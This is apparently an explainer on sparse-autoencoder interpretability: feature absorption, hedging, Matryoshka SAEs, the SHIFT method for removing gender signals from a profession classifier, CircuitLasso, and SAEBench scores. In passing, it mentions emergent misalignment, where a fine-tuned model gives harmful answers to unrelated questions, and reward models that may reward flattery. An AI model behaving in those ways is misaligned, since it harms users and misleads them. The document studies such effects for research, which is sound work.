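Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four concepts, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one, the common concept's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present. The rarer concept's latent fired at the right times, but its decoder direction was the sum of the two concepts' directions. The latents for the other two concepts remained correct.

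They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 3, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (The F1 score combines the share of a detector's hits that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's direction aligned only about a fifth as well with a probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the concept.

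Ablations confirmed that the model relied on the probe's direction in the word latent. On "short", ablating the word latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the word latent. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

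### Sparsity is only part of the cause

The sparsity penalty explains combinations and absorption, but not hedging, though it is often given as the only cause of merged latents. Hedging occurs when the penalty is zero and sometimes disappears when it is large. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, showed more hedging than L1 SAEs. The low-L0 problem is an intermediate case, because the limit on active latents leaves too few of them, but the SAE learns a mixture because doing so lowers the reconstruction error.

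| Mechanism | Part of the loss responsible | Condition | Effect of adding latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined latent | Sparsity | The concepts often occur together | More room for combinations |
| Hedging | Reconstruction error | Correlation, with too few latents | Less mixing |
| Too low an L0 | Reconstruction error, under a limit on active latents | Correlation, with more concepts per input than the limit allows | Probably raises the L0 required |
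| Absorption | Sparsity | One concept occurs only with another | More absorption |

Because hedging and absorption respond to width in opposite ways, changing the width alone cannot fix both. Hedging mixes the second concept into both the encoder and the decoder, while absorption leaves the general latent's decoder correct but keeps the latent from firing on some inputs where its concept is present.

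The Matryoshka SAE is an attempt to prevent absorption in wide dictionaries. It takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, because the first few latents form a small dictionary inside a larger one, and so on. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all the levels at once by adding up their reconstruction errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

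Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. An auxiliary term revives unused latents. If the first level includes the general latent for "starts with S" but not the specific one for "short", the general latent has to fire on "short", because the first level would otherwise reconstruct that word badly.

In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that still fired on them. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction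 was slightly less accurate, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72. Matryoshka SAEs also did better on SCR, a benchmark that removes a spurious signal from a classifier by ablating latents.

But the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore give each level's loss an adjustable weight. Hedging adds a positive component of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one, so the right weight can make them cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three, and the general latent's encoder still had a positive component of the most common concept and a small negative component of the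 rarest. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each level's weight to about three-quarters of the next larger level's weight improved several benchmark scores over both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE.

### Perfect correlation

If two concepts always occur together in the SAE's training data, as gender and profession do in the ambiguous set, none of these adjustments can separate them. The reconstruction error is the same for the true directions as for any others with the same sum. The L1 penalty then favors the merged latent, because the sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. Before shrinkage, the penalty is 2λ for separate latents at right angles and √2λ for the merged latent.

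A less obvious case is the toy data with colours and shapes, where every input has exactly one of each but no colour always accompanies the same shape. Adding any vector to all the colour directions and subtracting the same vector from all the shape directions leaves the activation of every coloured shape unchanged. A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* makes the general point, without a formal argument, that extra terms in the loss cannot recover the original directions if other directions would have produced the same dataset.

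These limits depend only on the SAE's training data. A dictionary that has learned to separate gender from profession on general text still separates them when applied to the ambiguous set.

Even when signals are not perfectly correlated, overlapping directions can allow several decompositions of the same activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a possible remedy by Chen and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models around a fixed SAE so that the models' activations became sparse sums of the SAE's directions. This makes the activations easier to decompose, but the results describe the fine-tuned model and not necessarily the original.

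### Labels and ablations of a merged latent

A merged latent can have an accurate label and still give misleading ablation results. In the earlier example, the dictionary has one latent for "woman" and one merged latent m for "woman" and "nurse". Ignoring shrinkage, m fires at 1.41 for female nurses, at 0.71 for male nurses and not at all for anyone else. Because m fires for every nurse and only for nurses, a researcher might reasonably label it "nurse", even though half of its decoder direction represents gender.

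Of the two classifiers in the earlier example, model A reads only the profession direction and model B reads only the gender direction. The ablation subtracts only m's contribution from the activation.

| Biography | A's score before and after | B's score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Male nurse | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Woman in another profession | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

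For female nurses, ablating m has the same effect on both models. A researcher who trusted the label would conclude that B uses profession, although it uses only gender. For male nurses, the ablation changes B's score although the original activation contained no "woman" signal to remove. Ablating m changes both models' outputs, so m is a causal feature in the interpretability sense, but the result doesn't identify which concept either model uses.

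The "woman" latent is misleading in a different way. It is off for female nurses because m includes its direction there. Someone who wanted to remove gender from model B might ablate this latent and find that B still calls every female nurse a nurse. They might then conclude that gender has no effect on B's answers for those biographies, when it determines them.

Hedging has milder effects. If a classifier uses only f₂, ablating the single latent with cosines of 0.96 and 0.29 lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0.64 when both concepts are present. A researcher who had labelled the latent f₁ would see an apparent effect of f₁ on a classifier that doesn't use it.

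A researcher can investigate a suspected mixture with the test from the "short" example, in which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues removed a probe's direction from a latent before ablating it. If removing the gender direction from m eliminates m's effect on a classifier, the effect came from gender. But the test needs a reliable gender direction, which a probe trained on the ambiguous set cannot provide because the gender and profession labels in that set are identical. The researcher would need biographies in which those labels differ.

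## Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used both senses of "causal feature" in one experiment. They took the classifier they had trained on male professors and female nurses, found the latents it used, and ablated those they judged irrelevant to profession. They call this method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

Most ways of removing an unintended signal from a classifier need labelled examples in which the signal and the label disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody has such examples. This can happen when all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all the X-rays of healthy patients come from another. They also have in mind language models trained on human approval. A model that does what is desirable and a model that does what evaluators approve of earn the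 same reward on tasks that evaluators can judge correctly, but they may behave differently on tasks too hard for evaluators to judge.

### The four steps

SHIFT requires a classifier built on a language model, the classifier's labelled training data, and SAEs for the model's components. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's performance on its training data, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
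2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the latents judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablations in place.

For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and on the attention output, MLP output and overall output of every layer. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents. The probe's input was the averaged activations of the second-to-last layer, which they chose for its accuracy on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. They then used the ambiguous set to estimate the indirect effect of zeroing each latent, and found 67 latents with effects above their threshold.

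Marks and colleagues judged each latent by the words it made more likely and by the passages on which it fired most strongly in a large collection of general text. They used no further biographies for this, labelled or unlabelled. Many of the 67 latents responded to gendered pronouns or names. A few carried information about profession, including one that fired on "nurse" and "RN" and one that fired on passages about science and academia. They kept the nursing latent and ablated a latent for female-related words that made "husband" and "née" more likely. They judged 55 latents irrelevant, which left 12. In the optional fourth step, they retrained the probe but not the language model.

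### What the dictionary and the person each contributed

The first step lists the latents the classifier uses. On the ambiguous set, gender latents and profession latents both help it reach the right label, so a latent for "she" and a latent for "RN" are listed for the same reason, and their effects don't show that one of them is a proxy.

A designer who wanted to predict gender from the same biographies would use the same 0/1 labels and so get the same probe and the same 67 latents. They would keep the latents for pronouns and names and ablate the ones for nursing and academia.

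Marks and colleagues asked whether a latent was relevant to the task, which is a question about the intended signal. The person's judgement is not strictly about causes, since even "RN" is only an effect of being a nurse. When they argue for the method, Marks and colleagues object to an unintended signal because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the label.

Marks and colleagues also claim that SHIFT works when nobody knows the unintended signals in advance. That is plausible here, since anyone who read through 67 latents and kept finding pronouns would suspect gender. But they both built the ambiguous set and judged the latents themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an uninformed person would judge them the same way. They acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and depend on the task.

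An annotator can also judge a latent correctly by its label and still leave the proxy in place. For example, an annotator could reasonably keep the merged "nurse" latent from the previous section, even though half of its direction represented gender.

### Results on two models

Marks and colleagues tested every classifier on the balanced set. In the table, the profession score is the percentage of biographies whose profession the classifier identified correctly. The gender score is the percentage for which its answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender should have a gender score of about 50. The worst-group score is the lowest profession accuracy among male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

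| Classifier | Profession, Pythia-70M | Profession, Gemma-2-2B | Gender, Pythia-70M | Gender, Gemma-2-2B | Worst group, Pythia-70M | Worst group, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
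| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Keyword probe | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

All these figures come from the version presented at ICLR 2025. The first version by Marks and colleagues, from 2024, has the same figures for Pythia-70M but no results for Gemma-2-2B and no random control. The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set, so it shows what a classifier could achieve with data that SHIFT does not use.

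Since the four groups are equally large, the profession score P and the gender score G also determine the accuracy for pairs of groups. For female nurses and male professors, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender. For male nurses and female professors, it never does. The average profession accuracy is therefore

P + G − 50 for female nurses and male professors, and

P − G + 50 for male nurses and female professors.

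For the original Pythia-70M classifier, these averages are 99.3 and 24.5. It was almost perfect on the two groups it had seen in training but misclassified about three-quarters of the people in the other two. SHIFT's 55 ablations changed the averages to 92.5 and 84.5, and retraining changed them to 95.1 and 91.1, a total loss of about 4 points on the groups seen in training and a gain of about 67 on the others.

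The 4-point gap that remains after retraining suggests that some gender information still reaches the probe. It could come from the 12 latents that Marks and colleagues kept, from latents whose effects fell below the threshold, or from the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. SHIFT leaves that part in place, and it accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the Pythia-70M dictionaries. Retraining on the ambiguous set does not discourage the probe from using the remaining gender information, because gender still predicts the label there. Retraining works only if the ablations have made gender a weaker signal than profession.

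On Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues judged 43 of 46 latents irrelevant and kept three. Average accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.5 per cent for male professors and female nurses, and rose from 35.8 to 74.5 per cent for male nurses and female professors. The classifier had therefore nearly stopped relying on gender but had become worse at recognising profession. The worst-group accuracy of 50.0 per cent must belong to male nurses or female professors, because if it belonged to either of the other two groups, the remaining one would have to exceed 100 per cent. Of male nurses and female professors, one group therefore scored 50 per cent and the other about 99. A general bias toward predicting one profession would produce this kind of split even without any reliance on gender, and retraining the probe can correct such a bias. With retraining, the classifier did as well as the oracle.

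Two choices make the Gemma-2-2B result a less clean test. Probes on many layers were equally accurate on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the layer where the original probe generalised worst. That layer left the most room for improvement, so the size of the gain is not typical of an arbitrary layer. They also set aside latents that fire mainly on the beginning-of-text marker. These latents can have large effects on the output, but nobody could interpret them, so the person judging the latents had no basis for a decision.

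### How good was the human judgement?

The feature skyline uses gender labels instead of a human judge to choose which latents to ablate. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the latents that contributed most to predicting gender, then ablated as many as the judge had. On Pythia-70M, this gave the same profession accuracy as SHIFT without retraining, 88.5 per cent, and almost the same gender score. On Gemma-2-2B, the skyline's profession accuracy was higher, at 80.8 per cent against 76.0. The judge, who looked only at general text, therefore chose about as well as a procedure that had the gender labels, at least on the smaller model.

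The skyline ranks latents by their effect on gender prediction, regardless of the loss in profession accuracy, so despite its name it isn't an upper limit, and a sensible person can beat it. SHIFT seems to do so on the worst group in Pythia-70M, by 76.0 to 62.9, but the 62.9 is doubtful. With four equal groups, the skyline's other two scores imply an average of 84.2 for male nurses and female professors, so the worse of the two would have to score at least 68.

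Ablating the same number of random latents changed almost nothing, which shows that the choice of latents matters. But this control is weak, because most latents are inactive on any given biography, and ablating an inactive latent has no effect on the model.

The comparison with neurons better shows what the dictionary adds. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used the balanced set to choose the neurons, as in the feature skyline. Ablating the 55 neurons most involved in predicting gender raised Pythia-70M's profession accuracy only to 75.5 per cent, because the same neurons also helped to predict profession. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating neurons lowered the worst-group score from 18.2 to 5.6. The comparison is not exact, since they set neurons to their averages and latents to zero. Still, when they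 used labels to identify the proxy in both cases, removing gender by ablating latents did much less damage to the prediction of profession.

With the keyword probe, a person names the intended signal instead of identifying the proxy, and nobody has to train a dictionary. The method adapts concept bottleneck models, which force a classifier to decide using a few named concepts. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "triage", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They represented each biography by 20 numbers, the cosine similarities between its average activation and the model's vectors for these words, and trained a probe on those numbers alone.

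The keyword probe did less well than SHIFT on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B it reached 90.2 per cent, compared with 76.0 for SHIFT before retraining and 95.0 afterwards. Much of the benefit is therefore available without a dictionary when a task's intended signal is easy to describe in 20 words. SHIFT has a clearer advantage when it is easier to recognise an irrelevant signal than to list all the relevant ones.

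### Would deleting words have been enough?

Neurons are a poor baseline if a method much simpler than a dictionary also works. Critics who reran the Pythia-70M experiment argued that one does, because these biographies indicate gender mostly through particular words.

Ten of the 55 ablated latents come from the embedding dictionary. Embeddings do not yet combine information from different tokens, so these latents can respond only to the token itself. Ablating just these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, compared with 88.5 and 76.0 per cent for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 per cent and a much lower worst-group accuracy of 58.5 per cent. Ablating latents that do little more than detect words like "she" was therefore enough to produce most of SHIFT's effect before retraining.

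The critics then tried removing gender without the dictionary. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. A probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. But at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had placed their probe, the same deletions gave 86.5 per cent. For a different model, the critics trained a probe on the averaged embeddings alone, without using any of the model's layers. After the deletions it reached 92.7 per cent, slightly more than the 89 per cent of a probe trained on balanced data with the words left in, though the critics caution that this ranking came from one random seed.

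These results are compatible with the traces of gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in the remaining vocabulary. Words about nursing and research probably distinguish nurses from professors much better than those traces do, so a probe gains little from using the traces.

On this dataset, a list of words does the same job as the SAE, so the experiment does not show that SAEs can do something useful that simpler tools cannot. The result is also weaker evidence about harder cases, because a dictionary containing only detectors for single words would have passed the test.

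The critics' results are consistent with the claims that the original classifier relied on gender and that ablating the chosen latents removed most of that reliance. If anything, they confirm both by a different method. The critics' alternatives also relied on human judgement. Someone who deletes "she" and "Mrs" has already decided that gender is the proxy, and the ten embedding latents were among those that Marks and colleagues had inspected and rejected. SHIFT can in principle reveal a proxy that nobody suspected, whereas a deletion list has to start from a suspicion, but in this case anyone who reads a few biographies from the ambiguous set will notice that all the nurses are women.

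The critics blame the dataset and don't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They say that later work has used more complex data with promising results, although still in fairly artificial settings. A better test would involve signals that no list of words can capture. They suggest, for example, applying SHIFT to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. An answer may earn a high score because it is correct or because it flatters the user, and a convincing application of SHIFT would remove the influence of flattery while preserving that of correctness.

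### Who identified the proxy in later experiments

Later researchers have kept the basic design of finding the internal directions that carry an unintended signal and removing them. They have changed how they rank the latents, when they ablate them and, most importantly for the two senses of "causal", who or what decides that a signal is unintended.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used the same biography task with different dictionaries in *Decoding Dark Matter*. An SAE trained on general text may have no latent for a concept that is rare there but common in a particular field. They therefore took five biographies as examples, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from a large collection, and continued training existing Pythia-70M dictionaries on them. They report that worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5 per cent when they used the specialised dictionaries to remove gender.

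In this version, Muhamed and colleagues selected latents with the feature skyline instead of human judgment, ranking them by their contribution to gender prediction on the balanced set. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 latents and chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. They used gender labels to identify the proxy and profession labels to decide how much of it to remove. This is a reasonable way to compare dictionaries because differences between annotators cannot affect the outcome, and the SCR benchmark automates the same idea. But it cannot be done with only the ambiguous set, and it measures whether a dictionary has separate latents for gender once someone has identified gender as the problem.

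Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, changed the first step. Their method, CircuitLasso, replaces estimated interventions with a regression on observed latent activations. For the biographies, they averaged the latents of one layer over all tokens to get a list z for each text, and solved

minimise ℓ(y, w·z) + λ‖w‖₁ over w,

where y is the profession label, ℓ is the prediction loss and w contains one weight per latent. The penalty sets most weights to zero or close to it. Yin and colleagues ranked the latents by the absolute size of their weights, inspected the top ones and identified those related to gender by hand. A person thus identified the proxy, as in SHIFT.

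CircuitLasso's accuracies were close to SHIFT's. On Pythia-70M, it reached 90.5 per cent for profession and 75.8 for the worst group, rising to 94.2 and 88.7 with retraining. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, it reached 81.5 per cent, or 96.9 with retraining, compared with 77.1 and 96.0 for SHIFT. The main gain was speed. On Gemma-2-9B, the computation before retraining took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither time includes the human inspection, which would take about an hour at one minute for each of the 59 latents that CircuitLasso selected on that model. The human inspection, which supplies the second sense of "causal", is therefore the slowest part of the procedure, and a faster ranking does not shorten it much.

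Their attempt to run SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B also partly tests whether its results replicate. They obtained 72.8 per cent accuracy for profession and 43.7 for the worst group, while Marks and colleagues reported 76.0 and 50.0. With retraining, they obtained 94.2 per cent, close to the published 95.0. A different selection of latents, or different judgements about them, could explain the gap without retraining.

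CircuitLasso also changes what "used by the model" refers to. Marks and colleagues ablated latents inside Pythia-70M, so the change passed through the remaining layers. Yin and colleagues fed the latents directly into their regression and never returned the altered activations to the language model. The regression's weights show exactly how much each latent counts in the regression, but not that the language model's own later layers use it.

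On the ambiguous set, the regression may also omit relevant latents. If two latents always rise and fall together, the loss and (once the latents are on the same scale) the penalty are the same however the weight is divided between them. So the regression may give all the weight to the gender latent and none to the profession latent, or the reverse. Yin and colleagues saw a related problem when they used regression to trace connections between layers of GPT-2 small. The regression linked a latent for "hunger" and "thirst" to a later latent for words ending in "-self". They attribute this to sentences that happen to contain both, and call the correlation spurious.

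In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) moved the ablation into training. They removed chosen directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model could not learn to solve the task using the concepts those directions represented. One of their cases was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The candidate directions came from SAEs or principal components, and people inspected them to decide which represented unwanted concepts. This is closer than the biographies to the situation SHIFT was designed for, because the unwanted behaviour was known but someone still had to work out which internal concepts were responsible for it.

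Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that screened job applicants. They found that realistic details about the employer brought out racial and gender biases that simple instructions against discrimination did not prevent. They located directions for race and gender by contrasting artificial examples that differed in those attributes, and neutralised the directions while the model made its decisions. They knew from the start which signals were unwanted, as is usual in hiring, so they did not need to use a sparse dictionary or inspect latents. Deleting words would have been less reliable here than in the biographies, because the models could also infer an applicant's background from indirect cues such as the applicant's college.

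## What the standard benchmarks reward

SHIFT requires a person to inspect dozens of latents for every classifier, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. Researchers who design SAEs therefore compare them with automatic scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight such scores and includes results for over 200 SAEs of seven designs.

Depending on the score, a high value can mean that latents match a named concept, that ablating them changes a probe's output, or that intervening on the dictionary changes the language model's output. Only a change in the language model's output is direct evidence that the model uses a feature. None of the eight scores tests whether a concept is a cause in the world, although the name Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) might suggest that one does.

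### Scores for matching a named concept

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents pick out a labelled concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or identifying the language of a text. For each task, SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text and selects the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a probe on those latents alone and reports the probe's accuracy on new texts, for k = 1, 2 and 5.

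No later layer of the language model runs during this test, so a high score can't show that the model uses the latents. The latents may not represent the intended signal either. Suppose half the biographies in a test belong to nurses, and 90 per cent of the nurses but 40 per cent of the others are women. A latent that fires for women would then classify 75 per cent of the biographies correctly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured similar average accuracies for single latents (k = 1), 72 and 76 per cent, in two standard Gemma-2-2B dictionaries.

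Automated interpretability measures how well a latent matches a verbal description. For each of 1,000 latents, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then reads the description and 14 new passages. In SAEBench, four of these are passages on which the latent fires, and ten are chosen at random. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71 per cent of the time, since most latents don't fire on random text.

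The sparse probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, not on what they contribute to the activation. Chanin showed this by shuffling a dictionary's decoder directions, so that each latent fired on the same texts as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Ablating a "nurse" latent in such a dictionary might subtract the direction for French poetry. Yet the sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

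The absorption score does depend on the decoder. It measures how far specific latents, such as one for "short", have taken over the direction of a general latent, such as one for "starts with S". The inputs are single tokens, and the named concepts are their first letters. SAEBench trains a probe for each letter and treats the probe's direction p as the true direction of the concept. For a token that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents for the letter only partly account for, the absorption is

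A / (A + M)

A is the total contribution of the absorbing latents along p, and M is the total contribution of the main latents. If the latent for "short" contributes 3 and the main latent contributes 1, the absorption is 0.75. SAEBench averages absorption over tokens and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score is better.

The original measure, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, also took into account how much ablating the absorbing latent affected the model's spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation step because ablating has no effect in later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token. Their version works at every layer but measures only how closely the latents match a probe's direction.

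### Scores that depend on the model's output

Loss recovered tests the whole dictionary at once on ordinary web text. SAEBench measures the model's prediction loss when it runs normally (H), when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation (H*), and when the activation is zero (H₀):

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If the model's loss is 2.5 with the original activations, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations ablated, the score is 0.98. A high score shows that the reconstruction keeps most of the information that later layers use, but not which latents they use or for what purpose. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, one that merges gender with profession can score as well as one that separates them. SAEBench's principal-component baseline reconstructs activations perfectly because it keeps every component active.

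The unlearning score measures whether a few latents can disable the model's knowledge of a subject. SAEBench finds latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a large negative value whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions that it could answer before. SAEBench tries several settings and keeps those that leave accuracy above 99 per cent on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. It then takes the lowest biology accuracy among those settings.

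A high unlearning score reflects a real effect on the model's output. However, the intervention sets latents to negative values, which they never take in normal operation, so it pushes the model's activation the opposite way as well as removing the latents' contribution. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few important latents like this can change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many other latents. A high score therefore doesn't show that the chosen latents hold all of the model's knowledge of the subject.

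RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) comes closest to testing whether the model uses a particular concept. Its inputs are prompts about cities and Nobel laureates, such as "Paris is in the country of". SAEBench copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the model complete the prompt. The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes, as when the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other attributes stay the same, as when the model still answers that people in Paris speak French. The final score is the average of the two.

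SAEBench learns which latents to transfer from 7,000 examples and tests the choice on 3,000 others. In Chanin's results, a standard Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about 65,000 latents scored 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, averaging 0.71. A comparison method that learns its own directions for the task scored 0.87.

These are interchange interventions on the language model itself, so a high score is evidence about how the model answers, subject to the earlier caution about dormant pathways. But the intervention succeeds when the model gives a false answer about Paris. A dictionary can therefore get a perfect score even though the benchmark doesn't test whether the model's normal answers are true or based on good evidence.

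RAVEL also includes gender as an attribute of Nobel laureates, along with field and country of birth. A high isolation score for gender would show that the model's answer about a laureate's gender can change without changing its answer about their field. This is similar to separating gender from profession in the biographies, but it doesn't require training a profession classifier.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

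*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR, which turns SHIFT into an automatic score. The evaluator trains a probe on the ambiguous set, ablates the latents most strongly associated with gender, and measures how well the probe then predicts profession on the balanced set.

To choose the latents, SAEBench trains a second probe to predict gender and gives each latent an attribution score:

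I = (d · w)(a₊ − a₋)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, w is the gender probe's weight vector, and a₊ and a₋ are the latent's average activations on biographies of women and of men. If a latent that fires on "she" has a d · w of 0.8 and average activations of 0.5 for women and 0 for men, its attribution I is 0.4. A latent for full stops that is equally active for both has an attribution of zero, whatever its direction. Because the probe is linear, I is exactly the latent's contribution to the difference between the probe's average scores for women and for men. SAEBench ablates the n latents with the largest absolute attributions, and its main results use n = 20.

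The 2024 paper also tried a procedure closer to SHIFT. It ranked latents by their attribution to the profession probe and had a language model judge which of them were unrelated to profession. The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). But SCR scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench left the judge out. It uses gender labels where SHIFT relied on human judgement, and the benchmark's designers decided in advance that gender counts as spurious.

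The score compares the accuracy of the original probe with its accuracy after the ablation and with that of an oracle, a probe trained directly on the desired concept:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A score of 0 means that the ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. An ablation that makes the probe worse gets a negative score. Applied to the SHIFT results of Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, the formula gives

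(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86

Marks and colleagues' feature skyline chose latents using gender labels, much as SCR does. It had the same accuracy, so it would get the same score. Neither is an official SCR score, because they ablated latents in many dictionaries at once. Karvonen and colleagues later raised profession accuracy to 90 per cent in the same setting with a single TopK dictionary.

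On Gemma-2-2B, the formula gives SHIFT 0.30 without retraining and 1.00 with it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that SCR doesn't include the retraining step. SCR can therefore penalise a dictionary for a problem in the probe.

### How a clean ablation can score badly

For example, a probe trained on the ambiguous set might have the score 0.4p + 0.6g − 0.5, where, as before, p is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, and g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The probe classifies a biography as "nurse" when the score is positive. The threshold of 0.5 is halfway between the values of 0.4p + 0.6g for the two kinds of biography in the training data. One dictionary has a latent that represents gender perfectly, so ablating it removes the whole gender term. Another dictionary represents gender less well, and ablating its gender latent removes two-thirds of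 the term.

| Biography | Before ablation | All of gender removed | Two-thirds of gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.5 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.1 (right) |
| Male professor | −0.5 (right) | −0.5 (right) | −0.5 (right) |
| Male nurse | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Female professor | 0.1 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) | −0.3 (right) |

Before the ablation, the probe is right half the time. After ablation with the perfect dictionary, it classifies everyone as a professor and is still right half the time, so the SCR score is 0. The worse dictionary raises accuracy to 75 per cent and scores 0.5. Changing the probe's constant from −0.5 to −0.2 after the perfect ablation would make every classification correct, and retraining would probably find such a value. The problem may be milder in real models, because they also have latents for words like "he", and ablating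 latents for both genders can leave the constant close to correct.

Chanin found a similar reversal when he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where the true directions are known, and compared them with a perfect dictionary. With ten latents ablated, the perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 SAEs. The constant in the probe is one possible explanation, since the artificial concepts are also either absent or present. Chanin describes SCR as choosing latents by the difference in their average activations, without the factor d · w, so his version may not match SAEBench's exactly.

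### The evaluator's probe

In SCR, the probe acts directly on the dictionary's output. SAEBench saves the language model's activations beforehand and ablates latents without running the model again. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every later layer. Marks and colleagues had passed most of their ablations through part of Pythia-70M before applying the probe.

A good SCR score therefore shows that some latents carry information the probe relied on, but not that the language model relies on those latents. How much the probe relies on gender also depends on how the evaluator trains it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B activations with large batches, it learned so little about gender that its answers matched the person's gender less than 55 per cent of the time. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two signals, and the researchers chose them because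 the benchmark can distinguish between dictionaries only if the probe uses both.

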